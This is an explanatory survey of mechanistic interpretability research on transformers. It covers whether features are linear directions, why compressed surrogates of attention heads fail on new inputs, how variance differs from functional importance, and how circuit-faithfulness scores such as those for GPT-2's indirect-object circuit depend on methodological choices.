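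A direction that controls a model's behaviour may be only part of the feature behind it. Researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by changing its activations along one direction, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, perhaps across several layers. They conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There is good evidence that some features are linear, but also substantial evidence against the claim that all of them are.

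### Features that several layers compute together

A feature may also develop over several layers, each of which adds part of it to the residual stream. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. Someone who examines only one layer would then see an incomplete version of the feature.

It is hard to show that several layers computed a feature together, because the residual stream is a running sum. Once a layer adds a direction to the stream, it stays there until a later layer cancels it. If the same feature appears at layers 5, 6 and 7, layer 5 may have computed it alone.

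One way to investigate cross-layer superposition is to train a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose entries can each cover several layers. Lindsey and others (2024) did this for an 18-layer model. According to Shi and colleagues, some features were strongly present in most layers, and some changed direction from one layer to the next. This fits the idea that features form gradually, but an early layer could also have produced a feature that later layers only amplified, so cross-layer superposition is possible but not established.

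Studying layers separately may make a computation look more complicated than it is, even if each feature comes from a single layer. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), a surrogate with separate dictionaries for each layer produced a chain of seven steps. A surrogate whose features could write to several layers represented the same thing with one feature in the first layer.

### Many small rules instead of one algorithm

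Even with all the features known, the computation could be hard to describe if it consisted of many special cases. To add two numbers, a person needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A system could instead store the answers for all pairs of two-digit numbers, which takes 8,100 entries. Each entry is easy to understand, but the system contains no shorter rule to find.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 report in which Lindsey and others used transcoders to trace how a model adds, and found a separate lookup feature for each sum. The model looks as if it uses a table, though this may be partly a result of the method. Transcoders describe a computation as many separate features, so they could produce a long list even if the model used a more general procedure. Lindsey and others proposed a different kind of surrogate, still under development, that might describe such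 computations more compactly.

Quanta Magazine reports that the original models also sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. Researchers have also found many independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one group. Haiku's two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" are a simple example of several processes contributing to one answer.

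*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses a 2023 DeepMind experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a specific task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse. Other parts of the model were probably involved, or the components had learned something narrower than the task.

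Researchers have found no single tidy algorithm behind the behaviour in these cases, but this doesn't show that most behaviour lacks one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics, but they also cite studies in which networks learned genuine algorithms.

### Can a short description capture terabytes of weights?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a more basic problem for mechanistic interpretability is how much an explanation must compress the model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That is a compression of at least a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place.

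They add that a short account can describe what a model usually does but loses the exceptions. Much of the model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and safety often depends on those cases. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

The number of weights isn't a good measure of how long an explanation has to be, though. An explanation of how a model looks up a state's capital doesn't need to list the capitals. When many groups of components do the same thing, one description can cover them all. But brevity alone doesn't make something an explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a compressed file isn't easier to understand than the original.

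More importantly, researchers rarely need to explain the whole model at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the aim as explaining a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, at a chosen level of precision. The explanation of the Dallas sentence fits on one line, yet it suggested the intervention that made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

A theorem by Adler and Shavit (2024) helps show where the compression argument applies. They consider a network that must compute a list of logical functions in whatever order its parameters specify. Ten outputs can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which take about 22 bits to tell apart, and 1,000 outputs need more than 8,500 bits. No description can be shorter than this and still work for every order, but one particular order may have a very short description, such as "alphabetical". Shi and colleagues also point out that the theorem limits only descriptions that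 must work for a whole family of functions. A trained language model is one particular function, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short description of it or of one of its behaviours.

The reply has limits. The Chinchilla experiment suggests that a short account may fail as soon as the task changes a little, and a collection of accounts that covered every such change would no longer be short. Some questions also concern all of a model's behaviour. To show that a model never does something, a researcher needs to know about any exceptions, which an explanation of a few typical cases doesn't reveal. The compression argument is therefore a strong objection to a paragraph that claims to settle such a question, though a weak one to an explanation of how a model completes one kind of sentence.

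An explanation can fall between these extremes, too long to remember but possible to consult. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model, with about 67 million parameters, into simple parts, aiming for only a few to matter for any one input. Shi and colleagues report that about 6,500 to 7,000 parts remained in use, whether the method could use half as many parts as in the main experiment or four times as many. A researcher could look up the parts that matter for a given input. But the description is incomplete, because a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changed the output drastically. It is unknown whether a similar catalogue is possible for a model thousands of times larger.

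Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which they say they have used themselves. This method identifies such patterns and strengthens or weakens them. It gives up on describing a complete chain of steps, but still relies on some short descriptions of a model's internals being true and useful. Their argument is therefore mainly about the level at which researchers should look for such descriptions.

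### The assumption that people could understand the answer

The model's concepts may not make sense to people, although everything above assumes they would. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien concepts" if they affect a model's behaviour but people could never understand them, even with effort and good explanations. If a model relied heavily on such concepts, researchers might find every feature and still be unable to say what many of them meant.

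Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and its weak version is that they can understand most of it. The class consists of systems that contain explanatory knowledge up to some level of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for future work to define. They say they do not argue that the principle is true. They believe that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version, and that researchers should reconsider their work if someone refutes it.

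The principle doesn't directly contradict the compression argument. It lets people take as much time as they need and use notes and other tools, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott ask for something that fits in short-term memory. The table of 8,100 sums contains nothing alien, since anyone can understand every entry, but nobody can hold the whole table in mind. A large model could likewise satisfy the principle and still have no short explanation.

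The field may not need even the weak version, which concerns most of a model's important behaviour. A researcher who wants to know how a model names state capitals needs only the concepts involved in that task to be understandable. The intervention on "Texas" is evidence that at least one of them is, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the model. The many prompts that Lindsey and colleagues could not explain well may involve alien concepts, or their method may have missed something that people could understand.

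## Why can a compressed copy match a model on familiar inputs and fail on new ones?

People have to find a model's features in long lists of activations before they can understand them. Researchers often begin by compressing the activations, for example into two or three dimensions that they can plot, and then interpret this surrogate instead of the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested how well such surrogates match the original. They put the compressed activations back into the model and compared this altered copy with the original on familiar inputs and on inputs that differed systematically from the training data.

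### Three ways to simplify an attention head

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know what information in an attention head's keys and queries determines how much weight the head gives each position. They simplified the keys and queries in two ways and the attention weights in one.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) reduces the number of dimensions. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 training sequences and collected the keys and queries, $x_i$. SVD finds the direction $v_1$ along which these vectors extend furthest in total:

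$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

It then finds the best direction at right angles to $v_1$, and so on. The copy keeps only the part of each key and query that lies along the top $k$ directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (x \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Subtracting the average vector first turns the method into principal component analysis (PCA), and the sum then measures variance, or how much the vectors differ from each other along a direction.

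Clustering sorts the keys into a fixed number of groups of similar vectors, and does the same for the queries. The copy replaces each vector with the average of the nearest group. A researcher can then describe the head as a list of cases, such as "queries in this group attend to keys in that group".

One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries unchanged and puts all the attention weight on the highest-scoring position. It needs no sample of data, whereas SVD and clustering both depend on the sequences used to fit them.

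### Four dimensions are enough for familiar brackets

The main experiment used sequences of correctly nested brackets. After `([]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`, because the round bracket is the most recent one still open. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each model had two layers with one attention head each, and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The researchers scored each model on whether it chose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back.

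Here, a sequence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. One test set used structures from the training data with different bracket types. Others contained new structures, or nesting deeper than in training. The original models' accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

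The models seemed to work much like a known, human-written algorithm for this task. The first attention layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second searches for the most recent open bracket at the matching depth. The researchers simplified the head in the second layer.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the copy made the same prediction as the original almost every time on familiar structures. On new structures, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Copies made by clustering showed a similar gap. Judging the model by these copies would have underestimated how well it generalises.

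Length is unlikely to be the only reason the copy did worse on new structures. The familiar structures were much shorter, at most 30 brackets long, but the copy also did worse on new structures of up to 32 brackets.

A result in the study's appendix suggests, though, that the copy failed even on typical sequences from the distribution it was fitted to. There are so many possible structures that a fresh sample from that distribution consists almost entirely of new ones, and the results on such a sample were nearly identical to those on long new structures. The almost perfect match on "familiar" inputs came from an unusually easy test set. The deeper sequences are a clearer case of out-of-distribution inputs.

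The researchers examined a copy with eight dimensions. At depths seen in training, it made mistakes similar to the original's, usually attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. But at the new depths of 11 and 12, it failed in some cases where the original succeeded. The copy could help explain the original's mistakes at familiar depths but not at new ones.

### One-hot attention makes the model look better than it is

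The copy with one-hot attention closely matched the original model on both familiar and new structures. On deeper nesting, it slightly outperformed the original, so a researcher who relied on the copy would have overestimated the model.

This happens because the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most weight but gives too much to others. For example, it might put a weight of 0.4 on the correct square bracket and 0.3 on each of two round brackets. The round brackets have a combined weight of 0.6, so the model may close a round one instead. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the square bracket and gets the answer right. The simplification therefore removes a flaw that affects the original's behaviour, mostly at depths absent from its training data.

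### Copying names in computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character in the code. These models had four layers with four attention heads each, and keys and queries of 64 dimensions. The researchers compressed one head at a time and counted how often the copy's prediction matched the original's, using only cases that the original got right.

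Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which probably depend more on the characters just before them.

One head had an especially large effect on repeated words. It appeared to be an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the unfamiliar languages. The compressed head was therefore already a poor match on Java, and it was worse on the unfamiliar languages. This suggests that the model needs more of the head's dimensions to copy names in an unfamiliar language.

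New inputs don't always produce a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting produced no clear one, perhaps because other parts of the code give clues about which bracket comes next. In another experiment, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The training data contained the verb "jump" only on its own, but the copies matched the models as closely on longer instructions with "jump" as on those with familiar verbs. Earlier work found that models that generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would probably suit it too. The copies did slightly worse when the sequences were longer than in training.

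### Why a small direction can matter

SVD keeps the directions along which activations are largest, which may not be the ones that later steps depend on. For example, each key and query might contain two numbers. The first records whether a bracket's depth is even (+10) or odd (−10). The second is +1 or −1 and distinguishes between depths that are both even or both odd. If each value is equally common, the variances are 100 and 1, so the first number accounts for about 99% of the total variance.

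Now let a head look for an open bracket at depth 2, with the query (10, 1):

| Depth of bracket | Key | Score with both numbers | Score with odd-even number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (10, 1) | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | −99 | −100 |
| 4 | (10, −1) | 99 | 100 |

If familiar inputs only require a choice between depths 2 and 3, the compressed copy gets every one right. But if a new input requires a choice between depths 2 and 4, the original gives depth 2 about 88% of the weight, while the copy splits the weight equally. The copy would show no loss when tested on familiar inputs, and a 1% loss of information when measured by variance.

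Compressed copies of the bracket models made mistakes of this kind. When they attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of positions from the right one. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the copies kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lost the finer distinctions that the original used to generalise.

Training can leave important information with low variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report an easy and a hard property of a list of zeros and ones: the value of one entry, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation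 biases* (2025), a later discussion by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues. A plot of the top two principal components showed two neat clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

The order of learning explained part of the gap, since training the network on the hard property first narrowed it but didn't close it. A network can also compute a complicated property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. The gap also depended on how common a property was in the training data. These factors didn't change how the network used the two properties, since each determined one output.

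### Does variance mislead in language models?

In some language models, variance is almost as concentrated as in the two-number example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds about 93% of the variance in some middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In untrained versions of the same model, the top direction holds about 4% to 5%.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how much such directions matter in six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. Quemy moved the activations the same distance along different directions and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. The eight directions with the most variance had less effect than eight random ones, with an average divergence of 0.12 compared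 with 0.56. Eight directions chosen for their effect on the output averaged 6.0.

Compressing the final layer to the 32 directions with the most variance kept 99% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (A perplexity of 29.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.) Using 32 directions chosen for their effect on the token scores did only slightly better, at 236, so most of the damage seems to come from keeping so few dimensions rather than from choosing them by variance. All six models needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity.

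In the final layers of Pythia-70M and the Qwen models, where the variance is more spread out, directions chosen by variance did about as well as those chosen by their effect on the token scores. Choosing directions by variance can therefore work reasonably well in one model and poorly in another.

Compression also affects some words much more than others. With a method designed to preserve GPT-2's predictions, 34% of tokens needed only eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128. Common words tended to be preserved better than rare ones. An average over ordinary text can hide this difference because common words make up most of the text.

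In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found similar damage when compressing the middle of GPT-2. Keeping 256 of 768 dimensions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Salfati works for a company that develops compression methods, and both studies are preprints. But in both, preserving a high percentage of the variance didn't guarantee good predictions.

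A direction with high variance can still matter, because a model can depend on a large constant value along it without using the variation around that value. Transformers develop a few extremely large activations that stay almost constant across inputs, and *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. Quemy removed the variation along GPT-2's two dominant directions but kept the average value along each, and predictions on a sample passage didn't get worse.

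### Would broader data close the gap?

Friedman and colleagues ask whether their surrogates failed only because the sample used to fit them was too narrow. Broader data might help in some cases. For example, if the sample contained more deeply nested brackets, clustering could create groups for them.

But broader data can't help if a method still discards low-variance directions. If brackets at depths 2 and 4 were added to the sample in the two-number example, the odd-even number would still account for 99% of the variance, so SVD would still discard the smaller number. Choosing directions by their effect on the output wouldn't be enough either, because the smaller number has no effect on which bracket wins when inputs require only a choice between odd and even depths. A researcher would need both a measure of importance that doesn't rely on variance and inputs for which the smaller number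 matters.

Finding such inputs is hard when nobody knows in advance what will be new about them. Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the retina, which long relied on simple bars and grids. Later tests with more natural images showed that some cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no experiment with bars and grids could have shown.

Some evidence suggests the problem is milder for ordinary changes of subject. Quemy reports that compressions fitted to one collection of text worked on others without refitting. However, collections of ordinary prose may differ less from each other than familiar programming languages do from unfamiliar ones. The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers also fit to a sample of activations.

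Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small models on a few tasks and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors, because each simplified part would pass unusual activations to the next. Salfati's experiments support this concern. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B (attention and MLP layers together) with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. The errors added up, and each replacement changed the next one's inputs, so maps fitted to the original activations became less accurate.

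### A neuron that seems to change its meaning

An interpretation can depend on the dataset even when the model stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

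Each set of sentences would have supported a confident label. The researchers annotated 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences close together within a region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. People also see patterns that aren't there. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets of ten randomly chosen sentences.

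Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all four datasets, so not every interpretation is an illusion. They recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem may be smaller for neurons that promote one particular next token, especially if the examples come from varied text. It accepts that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if all its strongest examples came from one kind of text.

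### Can familiar inputs reveal what a model will do on new ones?

Researchers can't test every input, so they would like to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs from its activations on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether bracket sequences were valid. Every invalid sequence in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed on that data by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a model on `))((` shows which rule it uses, because the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested.

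Almost all the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but they differed from one another on new ones. Some checked the nesting and others counted brackets. A third group judged new sequences by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the invalid sequences in the familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule is left over from early training and the models suppress it on familiar inputs. If so, a compressed copy could lose the rule and still match the original on every familiar sequence.

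Even so, attention patterns on familiar sequences helped predict which rule a model would use on new ones. Models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually checked the nesting. But some of these heads worked against the rule that their presence predicted, and the effect of removing a head on familiar inputs correlated only weakly with the effect of removing it on new ones. Ablating a head on familiar inputs may therefore reveal little about what it does on new ones.

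Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, would answer correctly, based on its activations. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was within a given range. A simple classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers changed the currency format, its score fell to 0.627.

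The best method started from intermediate values that earlier interventions had shown to affect the answer. It copied these values from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly, then checked whether the model still gave the answer the values implied. It scored 0.907 on familiar prompts and 0.856 after the change of currency, and did best in eight of ten tests on altered inputs. A simple classifier trained on the same intermediate values fell from 0.955 to 0.693, so picking the right values wasn't enough by itself.

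Huang and colleagues used the original model's activations, so they didn't test whether a compressed copy would generalise the same way. Their method also requires a good account of how the model performs the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where they had only a partial account, the method did slightly worse on familiar questions than the model's own confidence.

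## Does a circuit cut out of a model show how the whole model works?

Huang and colleagues' best method relied on knowing which intermediate values lead to the model's answer. Researchers often look for such values by removing as much of the model as they can without losing a particular behaviour, then studying the circuit that remains. Compression, as in the bracket experiments, keeps all the components but simplifies what they carry, whereas a circuit is a surrogate made from a few of the model's own components, left unchanged. It can still mislead, because in the full model those components work alongside everything the researchers removed.

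### Finding the circuit for a missing name

In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

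Wang and colleagues first made prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's success by the logit difference, which is its score for the right name minus its score for the other one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

They also had to choose a replacement for a deleted head's output. They used the head's average output over sentences that fill the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This average doesn't depend on which name appears twice in the original sentence, but it preserves what the sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next. Researchers call this mean ablation.

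The search then worked backwards from the output. For each head, the researchers took its output from a three-name sentence and inserted it only along the direct paths to the final scores, so that no other head could react. They call this path patching. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. The next step was to find the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and then the heads that supply those. The result is a chain of three steps:

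1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before.
2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this information and reduce the name movers' attention to "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Two of them push against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The circuit leaves all the MLP layers in place without explaining them, even though the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

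To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with averages. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered most of it:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

Here $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference and $F(M)$ is the full model's. Researchers usually call this score faithfulness, but it measures how closely the circuit's output matches the model's, not mechanistic faithfulness.

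Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete, because a circuit can score highly while leaving out part of the mechanism. For example, if a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is sufficient for the right answer, one alone would score 100%, but describing only that one would omit half the mechanism. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The circuit and the model stayed similar when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

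A simpler circuit, which left out some heads, including those that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. It matched the model's output at least as well as the full circuit did, but did worse on the easier completeness tests. Choosing a circuit only by how well it matches the output could therefore favour the less complete explanation.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tried passages that introduced John and Mary, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then had John give something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers concede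 that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. It is still better evidence than the circuit matching the model's output on the original templates, because it uses sentences that weren't used to find the circuit.

### The score depends on what replaces the deleted parts

The 87% figure comes from one way of deleting heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. The score fell when they replaced each deleted head's output with its value from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and also when they ignored which positions in the sentence the circuit uses. It rose considerably when they deleted individual connections between components instead of whole heads.

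The version that best represents the original hypothesis deletes connections and distinguishes between positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit usually preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit, and might have chosen different connections, if they had seen such scores.

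How much of the full model's performance a circuit appears to recover also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.4 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.9/2.05, or about 93%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 85% and 400%, which average 242.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

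Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. However, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores tend to occur when the full model has almost no preference. In the second prompt above, the circuit misses by only 0.3, but it scores 400% because the model's preference is only 0.1. The extreme percentages are therefore weak evidence about the circuit. Reporting the gap alongside the percentage would be more informative.

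The choice of replacement can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from human-written code, whose workings were therefore known. One of them calculated, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far were "x". One of its connections carried only position numbers, which are the same for every text of a given length. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position numbers, so the connection has to be included.

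Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuits in these transformers perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the circuits and to search for them. Earlier research had found that the methods failed, but it defined the correct circuits as those needed when other activations are set to zero, while the methods replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so.

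The same applies to the sentence about Mary and John. If researchers replaced the deleted parts with zeros, the circuit would have to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Replacing them with averages preserves that tendency, so the circuit only has to include what determines which name the model predicts. Both tests are reasonable, but a score means little unless the researchers say which one they used. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies, and each had used a different combination of methodological choices.

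Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. Researchers state which changes to a component's inputs should make no difference if their explanation is right, make those changes throughout the model, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. This requires treating each path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which already gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths often makes the approach infeasible.

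### Heads that take over from deleted ones

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues deleted them all at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead, which is the self-repair mentioned earlier. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the deletion and called them backup name movers. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the deletion. The other four had done different things, including one that mainly attended to "John" and copied it.

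Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They didn't test this.

Self-repair can hide how much a head normally contributes. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit difference, but when it is deleted, other heads make up 2.8 of them. The measured effect is only 0.2, so an automatic search might discard the head as unimportant. Path patching avoids this problem for direct effects on the output because it keeps later heads from changing their output in response. Path patching could therefore detect the name movers.

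The 26-head circuit includes both the heads that normally perform the task and the backups that take over mainly when those heads are damaged. An explanation of how the model completes an ordinary sentence could leave out most of the backups, but anyone trying to remove a behaviour by deleting heads has to account for them, because they may restore it.

### Different sentences, different circuits

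Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, but later methods do most of the work automatically. Edge attribution patching scores every connection by how much its activation changes between an altered prompt and the original one, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to that activation:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \times \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

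Here $a$ is the activation and $M$ is the measure of success. Estimating the sensitivities takes only two runs of the model and one backward pass. The result is approximate because the sensitivity can change between the two prompts. A refinement called EAP-IG moves the input from one prompt to the other in small steps and averages the sensitivity over them. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest scores.

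EAP-IG can produce quite different circuits from different samples of the same kind of prompt. Wu and colleagues traced part of this variation to the averaging, which gives every step the same weight even if the connection's activation barely changes during some of them. Their version weights the sensitivity at each step by how much the activation changes. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000, its circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. Some of the variation between circuits is therefore measurement error, which better methods can reduce.

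Rewording the prompts can also change which circuit researchers find. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentence openings such as "The book on the table", after which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group but almost no connections in common between the groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the prompt template in the task with names, in a task with numbers, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

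A circuit averaged over many templates may therefore combine pieces that the model never uses together on any single sentence. Using a circuit to control the model can also fail. In one case, researchers tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

Wu and colleagues' results show that researchers can't assume a circuit found with one template applies to another. They also conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because unlimited templates could still share a small number of circuits, and in their main example there were only two groups. Different connections also don't prove that the model uses a different algorithm, because two sets of heads could carry out the same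 steps.

They also tested whether models with mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, would use the same circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the few connections they had left.

### An intervention that works through an unused pathway

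Deleting whole heads is a coarse intervention because a head can carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore also change only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing such a component can make the model behave as though a name had changed, even if the model doesn't store the name there.

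For example, a layer could have three neurons, A, B and C, and an input of +1 for "John" and −1 for "Mary". A and C copy the input, and B is always zero. The output is 2B + C, so A does not affect it.

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Mary" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "John", with A + B changed to match "Mary" | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A researcher might notice that the activations of neurons A and B add up to 1 for "John" and −1 for "Mary", and test whether the model stores the name along the direction that weights A and B equally. She runs the model on "John" and subtracts 1 from each activation, so that their sum is −1. The output changes to −1, the same output as for "Mary".

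But the model normally uses only C, which still encodes "John" after the intervention. A encodes the name but has no effect on the output. B can affect the output but is normally inactive, and the intervention activated it. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway. In this example, the researcher could discover the mistake by setting one neuron at a time to its value for "Mary", because only changing C changes the output.

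Makelov and colleagues don't reject such interventions altogether, but argue that researchers need further evidence that a direction is the one the model uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions that appeared in practice to how the interventions were trained and evaluated in the original experiments. Even so, they say the examples have moved the field forward.

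The disagreement is partly about the purpose of an intervention. In the three-neuron example, changing A + B reliably switches the output from one name to the other, which is enough for researchers who only want to control the model. But researchers who want to know how the model handles names without intervention would get the wrong answer from this direction, because B is normally inactive. The reply limits how often they should expect this error, but they still can't rule it out by seeing the output change.

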